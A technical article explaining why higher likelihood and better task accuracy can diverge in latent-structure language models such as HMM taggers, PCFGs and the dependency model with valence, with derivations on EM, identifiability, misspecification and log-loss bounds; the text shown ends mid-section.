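# When Higher Likelihood and Better Task Accuracy Diverge in Learned Structured Models

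## What likelihood measures and what task accuracy measures

People usually train probabilistic models of language by maximum likelihood, adjusting the parameters to give the training text as much probability as possible. They then use the model for another task, such as tagging parts of speech, parsing sentences or answering questions, and score it by how often its output is right. Likelihood and accuracy often improve together, but improving one does not guarantee improving the other, and in some well-documented cases one rises while the other falls.

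An early case comes from part-of-speech tagging. Merialdo (1994), in *Tagging English Text with a Probabilistic Model*, built a tagger by counting tags in about 40,000 hand-tagged news sentences, and it correctly tagged 97.0% of the words in 2,000 other sentences. Training then continued on the same sentences with the tags removed, using an algorithm that never lowers the probability the model assigns to the words. Accuracy nevertheless dropped on each of the ten passes and ended at 95.2%, with errors rising from 1,365 to 2,183 out of 45,583 words.

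### Three likelihoods

A tagger of this kind is a structured model, meaning a probabilistic model whose output has interdependent parts. Write $x$ for the words of a sentence and $y$ for the structure behind them, here the sequence of tags. When the training data do not show $y$, it is a latent variable, a quantity that the model posits and nobody has observed. A model with parameters $\theta$ gives a probability to every pair of sentence and structure, and this is the joint likelihood:

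$$p_\theta(x, y)$$

Adding up the joint likelihood over every structure the sentence could have gives the marginal likelihood, the probability of the words alone:

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(x, y)$$

Dividing the joint by the marginal gives the conditional likelihood, the probability of a structure once the words are known:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{p_\theta(x, y)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

From here on, "likelihood" alone means the marginal likelihood, because training on raw text maximises it. Accuracy depends on the conditional likelihood, because a tagger or parser picks its answer by comparing possible structures for the same sentence.

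A model can assign a sentence a higher likelihood than another model does and still analyze it less accurately. Suppose a sentence has two possible analyses, A and B, and A is correct. One model assigns a probability of 0.03 to the pair (sentence, A) and 0.01 to (sentence, B), so the sentence has a total probability of 0.04 and the model predicts A. A second model assigns them 0.02 and 0.04, so the total is 0.06 and the model predicts B. Someone who sees only the sentence, and not its correct analysis, would prefer the second model because it gives the sentence a higher likelihood.

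With labelled data, one can avoid the problem by maximising the joint likelihood (generative training) or the conditional likelihood (discriminative training) of the correct structures. Without labels, one can maximise only the marginal likelihood of $x$. *Analyzing the Errors of Unsupervised Learning* (Liang and Klein, 2008) notes that learning then depends only on the distribution over $x$, while the error people care about depends on the distribution over $y$.

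### How EM raises the likelihood

Merialdo's experiment used expectation-maximisation (EM). When the data are labelled, maximising the joint likelihood of a simple tagger only requires counting. For example, the probability that a verb follows a noun is the number of times a verb followed a noun, divided by the number of nouns. Without labels, those counts are unavailable, so EM uses expected counts instead.

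1. Choose starting parameters, at random or from a small labelled sample.
2. In the E-step, use the current parameters to compute $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each sentence, and collect fractional counts. If the current model makes "saw" a verb with probability 0.7 and a noun with probability 0.3 in some sentence, that sentence adds 0.7 to the count of "saw" as a verb and 0.3 to its count as a noun.
3. In the M-step, set each parameter to a ratio of expected counts, exactly as if they were real ones.
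4. Return to step 2, and stop when the likelihood hardly moves.

Listing every tag sequence or tree would take far too long, so implementations use dynamic programming, which computes the parts that structures have in common only once. For tagging models, the algorithm is called forward-backward or Baum-Welch. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook appendix *Hidden Markov Models*, call it the key unsupervised learning algorithm for such models. The version for grammars is the inside-outside algorithm.

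The proof that EM cannot lower the likelihood takes a few lines. Let $q(y)$ be any probability distribution over the structures of a sentence. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\log p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; F(q, \theta) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{p_\theta(x, y)}{q(y)}$$

with equality when $q(y) = p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The E-step makes exactly that choice of $q$ for the old parameters, so the bound touches the old log-likelihood. The M-step then holds $q$ fixed and picks the parameters that make $F$ as large as possible. Hence

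$$\log p_{\text{new}}(x) \;\ge\; F(q, \theta_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; F(q, \theta_{\text{old}}) = \log p_{\text{old}}(x)$$

and summing over sentences gives the same result for a whole corpus.

This guarantee applies only to the training sentences, and only to reaching a local maximum, which may lie well below the best one. Convergence can also be slow. Johnson (2007) found the likelihood still rising after several hundred passes in *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?* The proof also doesn't involve the correct structure. Elworthy (1994) made the same point about tagging in *Does Baum-Welch Re-estimation Help Taggers?*, noting that the algorithm converges on an optimum for the model, which need not agree with linguists' judgement of the tags.

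### Three models with hidden structure

Most of the classic evidence concerns three families of model. The sentence "Mary met the senator", an example from *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (Noji, 2016), is short enough to show how each one works.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates a chain of hidden states and then one word from each state. If the states are tags, the correct chain here is noun, verb, determiner, noun, and the joint likelihood is a product of transition and emission probabilities:

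$$p(\text{N} \mid \text{start})\,p(\text{Mary} \mid \text{N}) \cdot p(\text{V} \mid \text{N})\,p(\text{met} \mid \text{V}) \cdot p(\text{D} \mid \text{V})\,p(\text{the} \mid \text{D}) \cdot p(\text{N} \mid \text{D})\,p(\text{senator} \mid \text{N})$$

Johnson's HMMs have this form, with each tag depending on the one before it. In Merialdo's main model, each tag depends on the two before it. Merialdo used 76 tags, so without a dictionary to narrow the choice, these four words would have 76⁴ possible taggings, or about 33 million. The marginal likelihood is the sum over all of them.

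A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) generates a tree by rewriting symbols until only words remain. For example, the start symbol S might become a noun phrase and a verb phrase, the noun phrase might become "Mary", and the verb phrase might become a verb and another noun phrase. Each rule has a probability, and the probabilities of all the rules for one symbol sum to one. The probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to generate it. A different bracketing, such as one that groups "Mary met" into a phrase, is a different tree $y$ for the same sentence $x$.

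The dependency model with valence (DMV) has no phrases. It links each word to the words that depend on it, starting from the main verb. Klein and Manning (2004), in *Corpus-Based Induction of Syntactic Structure*, introduced it with two kinds of parameter: the probability of stopping, and the probability of choosing a particular dependent when the model does not stop. On the left of "met", the model declines to stop, chooses "Mary", then stops:

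$$p(\text{go on} \mid \text{met, left, none yet}) \cdot p(\text{Mary} \mid \text{met, left}) \cdot p(\text{stop} \mid \text{met, left, one already})$$

It does the same on the right with "senator", which in turn takes "the" as a dependent on its left. (Klein and Manning used word classes, so their parameters describe verbs and nouns rather than particular words.) Separate stopping probabilities before and after the first dependent let the model learn valence, for instance that a verb normally has one subject. Earlier dependency models could not represent this, and when two nouns came before a verb, they attached both to the verb.

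### Scoring the output

All the task scores below compare the model's output with a gold standard, the human annotation that evaluators treat as correct. For taggers, the usual score is tagging accuracy, the percentage of words with the right tag. Almost half the words in Merialdo's text had only one possible tag in the dictionary, and even choosing at random among the permitted tags scored 77.0%. Elworthy therefore counted only the ambiguous words. On one of his test sets, where about 32% of the words were ambiguous, an accuracy of 95.96% on those words corresponds to 98.69% overall. A two-point fall in overall accuracy, like Merialdo's, is therefore a much larger fall on the ambiguous words.

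Phrase-structure parsers are scored by bracketing F1. The evaluator turns each tree into a set of brackets, each with a start, an end and usually a label. Precision is the share of the parser's brackets that are in the gold tree, and recall is the share of gold brackets that the parser found. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. *Parser Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, computes these scores for "She saw it". The gold tree has four brackets, not counting the part-of-speech tags. A parser that wrongly groups "She saw" into a noun phrase outputs three brackets, and two are correct, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57.

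The usual accuracy measure for dependency parsers is the attachment score, the percentage of words linked to the correct head. The unlabelled score requires only the correct head, while the labelled score also requires the correct relation, such as subject or object. In *Dependency Parsing*, another chapter of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin compare a parser's output for "Book me the flight through Houston" with the correct parse. The parser finds the right head for five of the six words but the right head and relation for only four, so the unlabelled score is 5/6 and the labelled score is 2/3. The DMV does not name its relations, so only unlabelled scores apply to it.

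A gold standard also contains conventions, and a model can lose points for a reasonable analysis that breaks one. Klein and Manning's DMV linked 43.2% of words to the correct head on short *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Its most common disagreement with the gold trees was to make "the" the head of a phrase like "the senator", where the annotation has the noun. A good deal of linguistic research supports the model's choice. When Klein and Manning changed this rule in the gold trees, the same output scored 55.7%. Some of the apparent divergence between likelihood and accuracy may therefore come from scoring one defensible analysis against another. Noji calls this kind of evaluation inherently flawed for that reason, but notes that most work on learning grammars from raw text relies on it.

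### Giving names to hidden states

When an HMM is trained on raw text, its states are only numbered, so each state must be matched to a tag before accuracy can be scored. Merialdo's model did not need this step because its states were tags from the start and a dictionary fixed which tags each word could have. The DMV does not need it either, because it has no hidden labels. Johnson describes two ways of matching states to tags. The many-to-1 mapping gives each state the gold tag it coincides with most often, and several states may share a tag. The 1-to-1 mapping assigns each tag to at most one state, pairing them greedily until either the states or the tags run out, and words in leftover states count as errors.

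If a text has 60 nouns and 40 verbs, and a model puts 35 of the nouns in one state, the other 25 in a second and all the verbs in a third, many-to-1 accuracy is 100%. The 1-to-1 mapping allows only one state to be labelled "noun", so accuracy is 75%. Which figure is fairer depends on whether splitting the nouns was a mistake. The weakness of many-to-1 accuracy is that a model with a separate state for every word in the text would score perfectly, while 1-to-1 accuracy penalizes any distinction finer than the annotators'. Johnson's 50-state HMMs, trained by EM, averaged 0.62 on the many-to-1 measure and 0.40 on the 1-to-1 measure for the same output.

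### Log-perplexity and bits per byte

Raw likelihoods shrink as texts get longer, so researchers report an average. For a text $x$ of $N$ tokens (words, or the word fragments that current language models use), log-perplexity is

$$-\frac{1}{N} \log p_\theta(x)$$

Log-perplexity is the same quantity as cross-entropy loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of this number. Merialdo describes perplexity as an average branching factor: a model with a perplexity of 16 is as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones, and its log-perplexity is 4 bits. Some older papers use the word differently. Elworthy found that perplexity did not correlate strongly with tagging accuracy, but his "perplexity" measures the model's uncertainty among tags, so the finding is not direct evidence about likelihood.

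Averages per token mislead when two models cut text into tokens differently. Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for everyone:

$$-\frac{1}{B} \log_2 p_\theta(x)$$

Suppose one model splits a 5,000-byte text into 1,000 tokens and uses 4 bits per token, while another splits it into 1,250 tokens and uses 3.4 bits per token. The second model has the lower log-perplexity, but it is the worse model of the text because it uses 4,250 bits in total (0.85 per byte), while the first uses 4,000 (0.80 per byte).

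### Why this is not overfitting

Task accuracy can get worse even while held-out likelihood, the likelihood of data not used in training, keeps improving. This differs from overfitting, which is a natural first guess about Merialdo's tagger. In overfitting, the parameters fit accidents of the training sample, so the likelihood of the training data keeps rising while held-out likelihood starts to fall. The standard remedies are to use more data or to stop training at that point, but neither necessarily helps when accuracy falls while held-out likelihood is still improving.

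Merialdo's figures don't show which of the two happened. The accuracies come from held-out sentences, but the paper plots perplexity only for a run that began from uniform probabilities, and in that run accuracy rose. Liang and Klein give a stronger argument by dividing the error of a model trained on raw text into four parts. Optimisation error arises because EM stops at a local maximum, and estimation error because the training set is a finite sample. Overfitting is part of estimation error, which shrinks as data accumulate. Identifiability error and approximation error do not depend on the size of the sample, so they remain even for a model that maximises $\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)]$, the expected log-likelihood under the true distribution of sentences. Identifiability error arises when other parameters fit the sentences equally well with different structures (non-identifiability), and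 approximation error when no model in the family matches the true distribution (misspecification).

Held-out likelihood estimates that expected log-likelihood. A model could therefore have the best held-out likelihood its family allows and still return the wrong trees, and no amount of testing on new raw text would show the error. This is consistent with Merialdo's advice to check the tagger against held-out, hand-tagged text after each pass of EM and to stop as soon as it does worse than on the previous pass.

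## Theory: why fitting the data need not recover the hidden structure

The gap between likelihood and accuracy has an exact formula. Write $p^*(x, y)$ for the true distribution of sentences and their correct structures. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a model lies from it, by averaging the log-ratio of the true probability to the model's:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x,y) \,\|\, p_\theta(x,y)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\log \frac{p^*(x,y)}{p_\theta(x,y)}\right]$$

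It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Each joint probability is a marginal times a conditional, so the log-ratio splits in two:

$$\log \frac{p^*(x,y)}{p_\theta(x,y)} = \log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)} + \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Averaging both sides over $p^*$ gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x,y) \,\|\, p_\theta(x,y)\big) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big)}_{\text{marginal term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{p^*(x)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)\Big]}_{\text{conditional term}}$$

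Training on raw text aims only at the marginal term, because

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}[\log p^*(x)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(x) \,\|\, p_\theta(x)\big)$$

and $\mathbb{E}[\log p^*(x)]$ does not depend on the model. Accuracy depends on the conditional term. If that term is zero, the model's predictions are as good as the sentence allows, however badly it models the sentences themselves.

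The same parameters determine the marginal and conditional terms. When EM changes a rule probability to fit the sentences better, it also changes the posterior $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. The posterior often moves towards the truth, but the objective doesn't ensure this. If a family of models can make the observed sentences probable only through roughly correct structures, then shrinking the marginal term also shrinks the conditional term, and unsupervised learning works.

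### Four sources of error

Liang and Klein divide the gap between the truth and the parameters that EM returns into four successive errors. They measure each error by the mistakes in a model's best guesses on sentences drawn from $p^*$.

| Error | The gap it measures | Likelihood and accuracy | Does more raw text help? | Does better search help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation | From $p^*$ to $\theta_1^*$, the most accurate of the settings that maximise $\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)]$ | Likelihood can oppose accuracy | No | No, and it can hurt |
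| Identifiability | From $\theta_1^*$ to $\theta_2^*$, whichever of those settings the learner happens to get | Likelihood is the same whatever the accuracy | No | No |
| Estimation | From $\theta_2^*$ to $\hat\theta$, the setting that maximises likelihood on the finite training text | The sample estimates the likelihood badly | Yes | No |
| Optimisation | From $\hat\theta$ to $\hat\theta_{\text{EM}}$, where EM stops | The algorithm maximises the likelihood badly | Sometimes | Yes |

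The family may well contain better parameters than $\theta_1^*$, although the name "approximation error" suggests otherwise. Part of this error is a limit of the family, which no training method can remove. The rest comes from choosing parameters by marginal likelihood, and training on labelled data can reduce it.

More text can reduce optimisation error because a larger sample may give EM a smoother likelihood surface to climb. Liang and Klein interpret their experiments with artificial data this way. Better search is riskier, because if the global maximum of the likelihood is an inaccurate model, a learner that stops short of it may be more accurate than one that reaches it. Merialdo's advice to stop EM early relies on this possibility and gives up some likelihood to preserve some accuracy.

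### A parser that gains likelihood and loses accuracy

Liang and Klein briefly mention an example for the dependency model with valence (DMV) that is small enough to work by hand. Suppose every training sentence is the tag sequence DT JJ NN (determiner, adjective, noun, as in "the old senator"). In the correct tree, NN is the head of the other two words.

To generate that tree, NN must take two dependents on its left. It takes JJ, goes on with some probability $c$, takes DT, and then stops with probability $1 - c$. The DMV has a single distribution over the left dependents of NN, which stays the same after the first dependent, so the probabilities of JJ and DT add up to at most 1 and their product is at most 1/4. It also has a single stopping probability for every position after the first dependent, so $c(1-c)$ is at most 1/4 too. Every other choice can have probability 1. Hence

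$$p(\text{DT JJ NN}) \;\le\; \underbrace{\tfrac12}_{\text{choose JJ}} \cdot \underbrace{\tfrac12}_{\text{go on}} \cdot \underbrace{\tfrac12}_{\text{choose DT}} \cdot \underbrace{\tfrac12}_{\text{stop}} = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

The other 15/16 of the probability goes to sequences that never occur: 1/2 to "DT NN" and "JJ NN" together, 3/16 to wrong pairs of dependents such as "JJ DT NN", and 1/4 to sequences with three or more words before the noun.

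If NN instead takes only JJ as a dependent, and JJ takes DT, each head has exactly one dependent, so every choice, and therefore the sentence, can have probability 1. The log-likelihood per sentence rises from −2.77 to 0. But DT now has the wrong head, so correct attachments fall from three out of three to two, counting the choice of NN as the root.

For the model with the correct tree, the marginal term is 2.77 and the conditional term is 0. For the chain, the marginal term is 0 and the conditional term is infinite, because the model gives the correct tree zero probability. Maximising the joint likelihood on labelled sentences would therefore select the correct tree, while maximising the likelihood of raw text selects the chain.

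The DMV in this example can perfectly represent the true distribution of sentences, but not the true joint distribution of sentences and trees, so it is misspecified in the sense that matters for accuracy. Testing on held-out text would not reveal this, because the chain model predicts every new sentence with certainty.

More varied sentences do not necessarily help. Suppose half are "DT NN" and half are "DT JJ NN". With the correct trees, the best average log-likelihood is −1.91. If DT instead depends on JJ whenever there is an adjective, the best average is −0.69, the highest any model could reach when two sentences are equally likely.

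A richer model family doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose NN could use different probabilities for its first and second dependents, and could stop with certainty after two. The correct tree would then also give the sentence a probability of 1, so likelihood would no longer favour the chain, but it wouldn't favour the correct tree either.

### Structures with the same likelihood

The original DMV example also has ties. Three words have seven possible dependency trees, and five of them can give "DT JJ NN" a probability of 1 because no head in them takes two dependents on the same side. Of these five, two have two correct attachments, one has one, and two have none, including the tree that starts at DT and makes each word the head of the next. In Liang and Klein's terms, the drop from three correct attachments to two is approximation error, and any further drop, which depends on which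 of the five trees the learner reaches, is identifiability error.

The most familiar ties in likelihood come from renaming. Swapping the numbers of two hidden states in an HMM, or of two categories in a PCFG, does not change the probability of any text, so $k$ states have $k!$ equivalent numberings. Renaming does not lower accuracy once an evaluator has matched states to tags.

Splitting a state can lower accuracy. If the true source is an HMM with $K$ states, a model with $K + 1$ states can copy one of them and split the probability of entering it between the two copies without changing the probability of any text. Under the 1-to-1 measure, the words assigned to one of the copies count as errors.

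Grammars that fit the data equally well can assign very different trees. For example, a PCFG trained on text from an HMM can generate the chain from left to right with right-branching trees, or from right to left with left-branching ones. A Markov chain read backwards is still a Markov chain, so both grammars give every sentence the same probability. On a ten-word sentence, each tree has nine brackets, and the two trees share only the one around the whole sentence. If the gold trees branch to the right, the right-branching grammar has an F1 of 1 and the left-branching grammar has an F1 of 0.11.

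Liang and Klein also describe an HMM that handles common function words separately. At each position, the model draws from a shared list of function words with probability $q$, and otherwise from the state's own words. Setting $q$ to zero and mixing the function words into every state's own list gives the same distribution over text. Both versions therefore have the same likelihood, and only a prior over parameters could favour the one that keeps function words separate, as the designer wanted.

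How common is this among the models people use? Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, call a family identifiable if, for all but a negligible set of parameter settings, only finitely many others produce the same observations. (They allow finitely many because of renaming.) Their simplest counterexample is a dependency model of two-word sentences in which either word is equally likely to be the head. Let $M(a, b)$ be the probability that the head is $a$ and its dependent is $b$. If the model draws dependents from the same distribution on both sides, then

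$$p(\text{“}a\;b\text{”}) = \tfrac12\big[M(a,b) + M(b,a)\big]$$

The text is evidence of a sentence's total probability, but not of how that total is divided among the sentence's possible parses. A model in which "bark" is always the head of "dogs" and one in which "dogs" is always the head of "bark" fit two-word sentences equally well, however many there are.

For larger models, Hsu and colleagues used a numerical test. They picked a random parameter setting, computed how the observed probabilities respond to a small change in each parameter, and checked whether some combination of changes left those probabilities the same. PCFGs failed for sentences of three, four and five words, even with access to the full distribution of sentences. Grammars in which a node's two children are generated independently passed once sentences had three or four words, depending on which statistics the learner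 could observe. Simple dependency models passed from three words. To make the test tractable, the researchers used models in which the shape of the tree is drawn uniformly at random, so the results don't automatically carry over to the grammars in ordinary use. They show that longer sentences can distinguish parameter settings that short ones can't, but that for general PCFGs they may never do so.

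### Wrong models and unlabelled data

Misspecification causes similar trouble outside language. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, a post on learning human values from behaviour, Steinhardt considers a model that infers consumers' preferences from the drinks they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the data do not include the temperature. The model that best predicts purchases may then attribute the preference to another variable correlated with warm weather, or treat consumers as more erratic than they are. The hidden variable labelled "utility" therefore need not match the consumer's actual utility.

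Steinhardt distinguishes this from overfitting with the example of fitting a straight line to a curve. However many points there are, the best line depends on which part of the curve they come from. Likewise, the estimated value of a hidden variable in a misspecified model can change when the mix of data changes.

Mixing labelled and unlabelled data is one way to change that mix. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models*, analysed why adding unlabelled examples sometimes makes a classifier worse, and traced the damage to bias. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the training examples has labels. As the data grow, the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the parameters that maximise

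$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x,y)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)]$$

By the chain rule, the learner minimises the marginal term plus $\lambda$ times the conditional term. If the family contains the true joint distribution, one parameter setting makes both terms zero and is therefore optimal for every $\lambda$, so unlabelled data can only make the estimate less noisy. Otherwise, the estimate's limit moves from the joint optimum towards the marginal optimum as the unlabelled share grows, and error rises whenever the marginal optimum is less accurate than the joint optimum.

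The DT JJ NN sentences show how sharp the change can be. Give a share $\lambda$ of them the correct tree as a label and leave the rest unlabelled. Let $w$ be the expected share of all sentences, labelled or not, that have the correct tree under the fitted model. In EM's expected counts, NN then takes JJ in every sentence and DT in a share $w$ of them, and JJ takes DT in the rest. Turning these counts into probabilities gives

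$$p(x, \text{correct tree}) = \frac{w^3}{(1+w)^4}, \qquad p(x, \text{chain}) = \frac{1-w}{(1+w)^2}$$

Labelled sentences always count as correct, so $w$ must equal $\lambda + (1-\lambda)\,p(\text{correct tree} \mid x)$. The best solution satisfies $\lambda = w(1+2w)/(1+w)^2$ when $\lambda$ is below 3/4, and is $w = 1$ when $\lambda$ is above 3/4.

| Labelled share | Probability of the correct tree, given the sentence | Log-likelihood of the sentence | Correct attachments |
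|---|---|---|---|
| 75% or more | 1.00 | −2.77 | 3 of 3 |
| 70% | 0.68 | −2.49 | 3 of 3 |
| 50% | 0.15 | −1.60 | 2 of 3 |
| 25% | 0.01 | −0.75 | 2 of 3 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 of 3 at best |

The predicted tree switches at a labelled share of about 66%. A parser trained on 1,000 labelled sentences gets every tree right, but adding about 520 unlabelled copies of the same sentence makes it get every tree wrong, even though all the labels are correct and the likelihood has gone up. The example is unfavourable to unlabelled data because the sentences never vary, so there is no noise to remove. With few labels and varied text, the reduction in noise can outweigh the added bias, so unlabelled data can help even when the model is wrong.

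### How accurate the posterior has to be

Pinsker's inequality bounds the effect of posterior error on task accuracy. If the KL divergence between two distributions is $D$ nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. For this bound to guarantee that structures drawn from the model's posterior cause at most one percentage point more mistakes than structures drawn from the true one, $D$ must be no more than $2 \times 0.01^2$, or 0.0002 nats per sentence.

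That is tiny compared with ordinary log-likelihoods. A 20-word sentence has a log-probability of about −55 nats under a model with a perplexity of 16. An error of one part in a thousand, 0.055 nats, would allow up to 17 percentage points more mistakes if all of it lay in the posterior. Pinsker's inequality describes the worst case, and many posteriors with larger errors still give the right answer the highest probability. But a density that is nearly correct by the usual standards does not guarantee a usable posterior, and the marginal likelihood does not measure the posterior's error. Approximate inference can add error even if the parameters are right, because it substitutes a simpler distribution when the exact posterior takes too much computation.

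Arora and Risteski (2017), in *Provable benefits of representation learning*, replace the goal of high log probability with finding an encoder, a function that with high probability maps a data point to something close to the hidden value that generated it. They prove that such an encoder can exist only if, for most data points, nearly all the posterior probability lies near a single hidden value. In a topic model, which treats each document as a mixture of topics, a three-word document usually contains too little evidence to identify the mixture, even when the true parameters are known. For topic models whose topics are distinct enough, they restate an earlier guarantee in which the number of words a document needs grows with the square of the number of topics in it, but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

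Two neural networks can also make nearly the same predictions with differently arranged internal vectors. Many classifiers and language models turn an input into a vector $f(x)$ and each possible output into a vector $g(y)$, and make the probability of $y$ proportional to $\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))$. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then their internal vectors are the same up to an invertible linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not be even approximately true when the probabilities are only nearly equal. The proof starts with a model whose input vectors cluster around the output vectors, and constructs a second model by shuffling the clusters' positions. As the output vectors grow longer, both models put almost all the probability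 on the same answer for each input, so the KL divergence between them tends to zero. But the clusters remain arranged differently, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

When each input has a single correct label, both models can get arbitrarily close to the maximum likelihood. Their predictions agree, so accuracy on the trained task doesn't fall, but the difference between their vectors matters to anyone who wants to interpret them or reuse them for another task. Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar vectors in ordinary image classifiers that performed about equally well, although in their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks tended to learn more similar vectors.

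### When likelihood and accuracy must agree

By the chain rule, maximising the likelihood of raw text is certain to give the best possible predictions under three conditions:

1. The family contains the true joint distribution $p^*(x, y)$. Containing $p^*(x)$ is not enough, as the DT JJ NN example shows.
2. Every setting in the family that reproduces $p^*(x)$ also reproduces $p^*(y \mid x)$, apart from renamings that the evaluation undoes.
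3. The training text is large enough, and the search good enough, to reach the maximum of $\mathbb{E}[\log p_\theta(x)]$.

Some parameter setting then makes the marginal term zero, and the learner finds such a setting, where the conditional term is also zero. Steinhardt writes more simply that a well-specified model recovers the hidden variable as data accumulate, with technical conditions attached in the simpler regression case. Identifiability must be one of those conditions, because the left- and right-branching grammars both fit their data perfectly.

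The guarantee holds only at the maximum likelihood. If two models fall short of it, the one with the higher likelihood can be less accurate, because a smaller marginal term can come with a larger conditional term. The best possible accuracy may also be poor, as with the three-word documents. Even a model trained directly on correct answers can improve in likelihood without improving in accuracy, because of the effects of confidence and averaging.

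For grammars, some researchers have worked out what identifiability requires. Clark (2021), in *Beyond Chomsky normal form*, distinguishes weak learning, which recovers the distribution over sentences, from strong learning, which also recovers the grammar's structure and the distribution over trees. The distribution over sentences fixes the grammar and its probabilities if the grammar meets four requirements:

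- It is anchored: every category except the start symbol has at least one word that belongs to it alone.
- It is locally unambiguous: for every rule, some sentence uses that rule at the same place in all of its parses.
- It is minimal: no anchored grammar with fewer categories generates the same language.
- It is complete: it includes every rule that is consistent with the language, unless other rules already cover it.

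Recovering the grammar depends mainly on anchoring, the assumption that each hidden category has a word that belongs only to it. Such a word appears in the same contexts as its category, so a learner can study the category through the word. Suppose $a$ is such a word for category $A$ and $b$ is one for $B$. In Clark's parameterisation, the weight of a rule that rewrites $A$ as $B$ is then the smallest ratio, over all contexts, of the probability of the context given $b$ to its probability given $a$. Both probabilities are properties of the text. *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs* (Clark and Fijalkow, 2020) had already used this idea to build an estimator that converges on the true grammar from sentences alone, and the estimator performed well on samples of synthetic text.

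These results are consistent with Hsu and colleagues' finding that PCFGs in general are non-identifiable, because anchoring requires some word probabilities to be exactly zero, so anchored grammars make up a negligible part of the parameter space. The requirement is plausible for some categories of English ("the" is almost always a determiner) but harder to meet for larger phrases, each of which would need a single word of its own. Anchoring also guarantees only identifiability. Newspaper text does not come from a PCFG, so fitting a PCFG to it still violates the condition that the model family contain the true distribution.

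## Theory: how confidence and averaging separate likelihood from accuracy

Likelihood and accuracy can diverge even when the data show the correct answer $y$ to every input $x$. Suppose an evaluator scores a model by its log loss, $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, where lower is better. This score uses only the conditional likelihood, so the conflict between the marginal and conditional terms does not arise. But log loss depends on the model's confidence as well as its choices, and averaging over a long answer can hide the one token that makes the answer wrong.

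### What a low log loss guarantees

For a single input, let $q(y)$ be the true probability of label $y$ and $p(y)$ the probability the model gives it. The model's expected log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by $D = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, the excess log loss.

A classifier outputs the label $\hat y$ with the highest $p$, whereas the best possible answer is the label $y^*$ with the highest $q$. Its excess error is therefore $q(y^*) - q(\hat y)$. Since $p(\hat y) \ge p(y^*)$,

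$$q(y^*) - q(\hat y) \;\le\; \big[q(y^*) - p(y^*)\big] + \big[p(\hat y) - q(\hat y)\big] \;\le\; \sum_y |q(y) - p(y)|$$

Pinsker's inequality states that $D \ge \tfrac12 \big(\sum_y |q(y) - p(y)|\big)^2$, so

$$\text{excess error} \;\le\; \sqrt{2D}$$

The same bound holds for averages over many inputs because the square root is concave. It is twice the earlier bound of $\sqrt{D/2}$ for a single event because the classifier can underestimate one label's probability and overestimate another's.

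Reducing the excess log loss to zero therefore reduces the error to the lowest achievable level. Above zero, the guarantee is weak, because an excess of 0.02 nats allows 20 percentage points of extra error. This bound cannot be tightened much. Suppose label A is correct 60% of the time and B 40%, and a model gives them almost equal probabilities, with B's slightly higher. Its excess log loss is 0.0201 nats, yet it predicts B and is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. A model that gives A a probability of 0.9 has no excess error, but its excess log loss is 0.31 nats, about 15 times as large.

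Replacing log loss with a similar score does not solve the problem. In *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order*, Bao and Takatsu (2024) study losses that are lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, including log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities). They prove that, for a broad class of these losses, no general bound on the distance between the true and estimated probabilities can shrink faster than the square root of the excess loss.

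### How confidence changes the score

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, isolate the effect of confidence with a deliberately simple model. It chooses between two labels, is right with frequency $a$, and always gives its chosen label the same probability, $1-g$. When it is right, the correct label has probability $1-g$, and when it is wrong, the correct label has probability $g$. Its average log loss is

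$$L = -a\log(1-g) - (1-a)\log g$$

A model that is 90% accurate and 99.9% confident has an average log loss of 0.69 nats, nearly all of it from the 10% of answers it gets wrong. A model that is 80% accurate and 80% confident has a log loss of 0.50, so anyone choosing by log loss would pick the less accurate model. Assigning 50% to each of two labels gives a log loss of 0.693, almost the same as that of the 90% accurate model.

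How much more accurate must a model become to justify greater confidence? If the new model gives its chosen label probability $1-h$, its log loss equals the old model's $L$ when its accuracy is

$$a' = \frac{L + \log h}{\log h - \log(1-h)}$$

Plotting $a'$ against the change in confidence gives what Veličković and colleagues call an iso-perplexity curve. A new model above the curve has a lower log loss than the old one, and a new model below it has a higher log loss, whichever is more accurate. The formula gives these values for three starting points:

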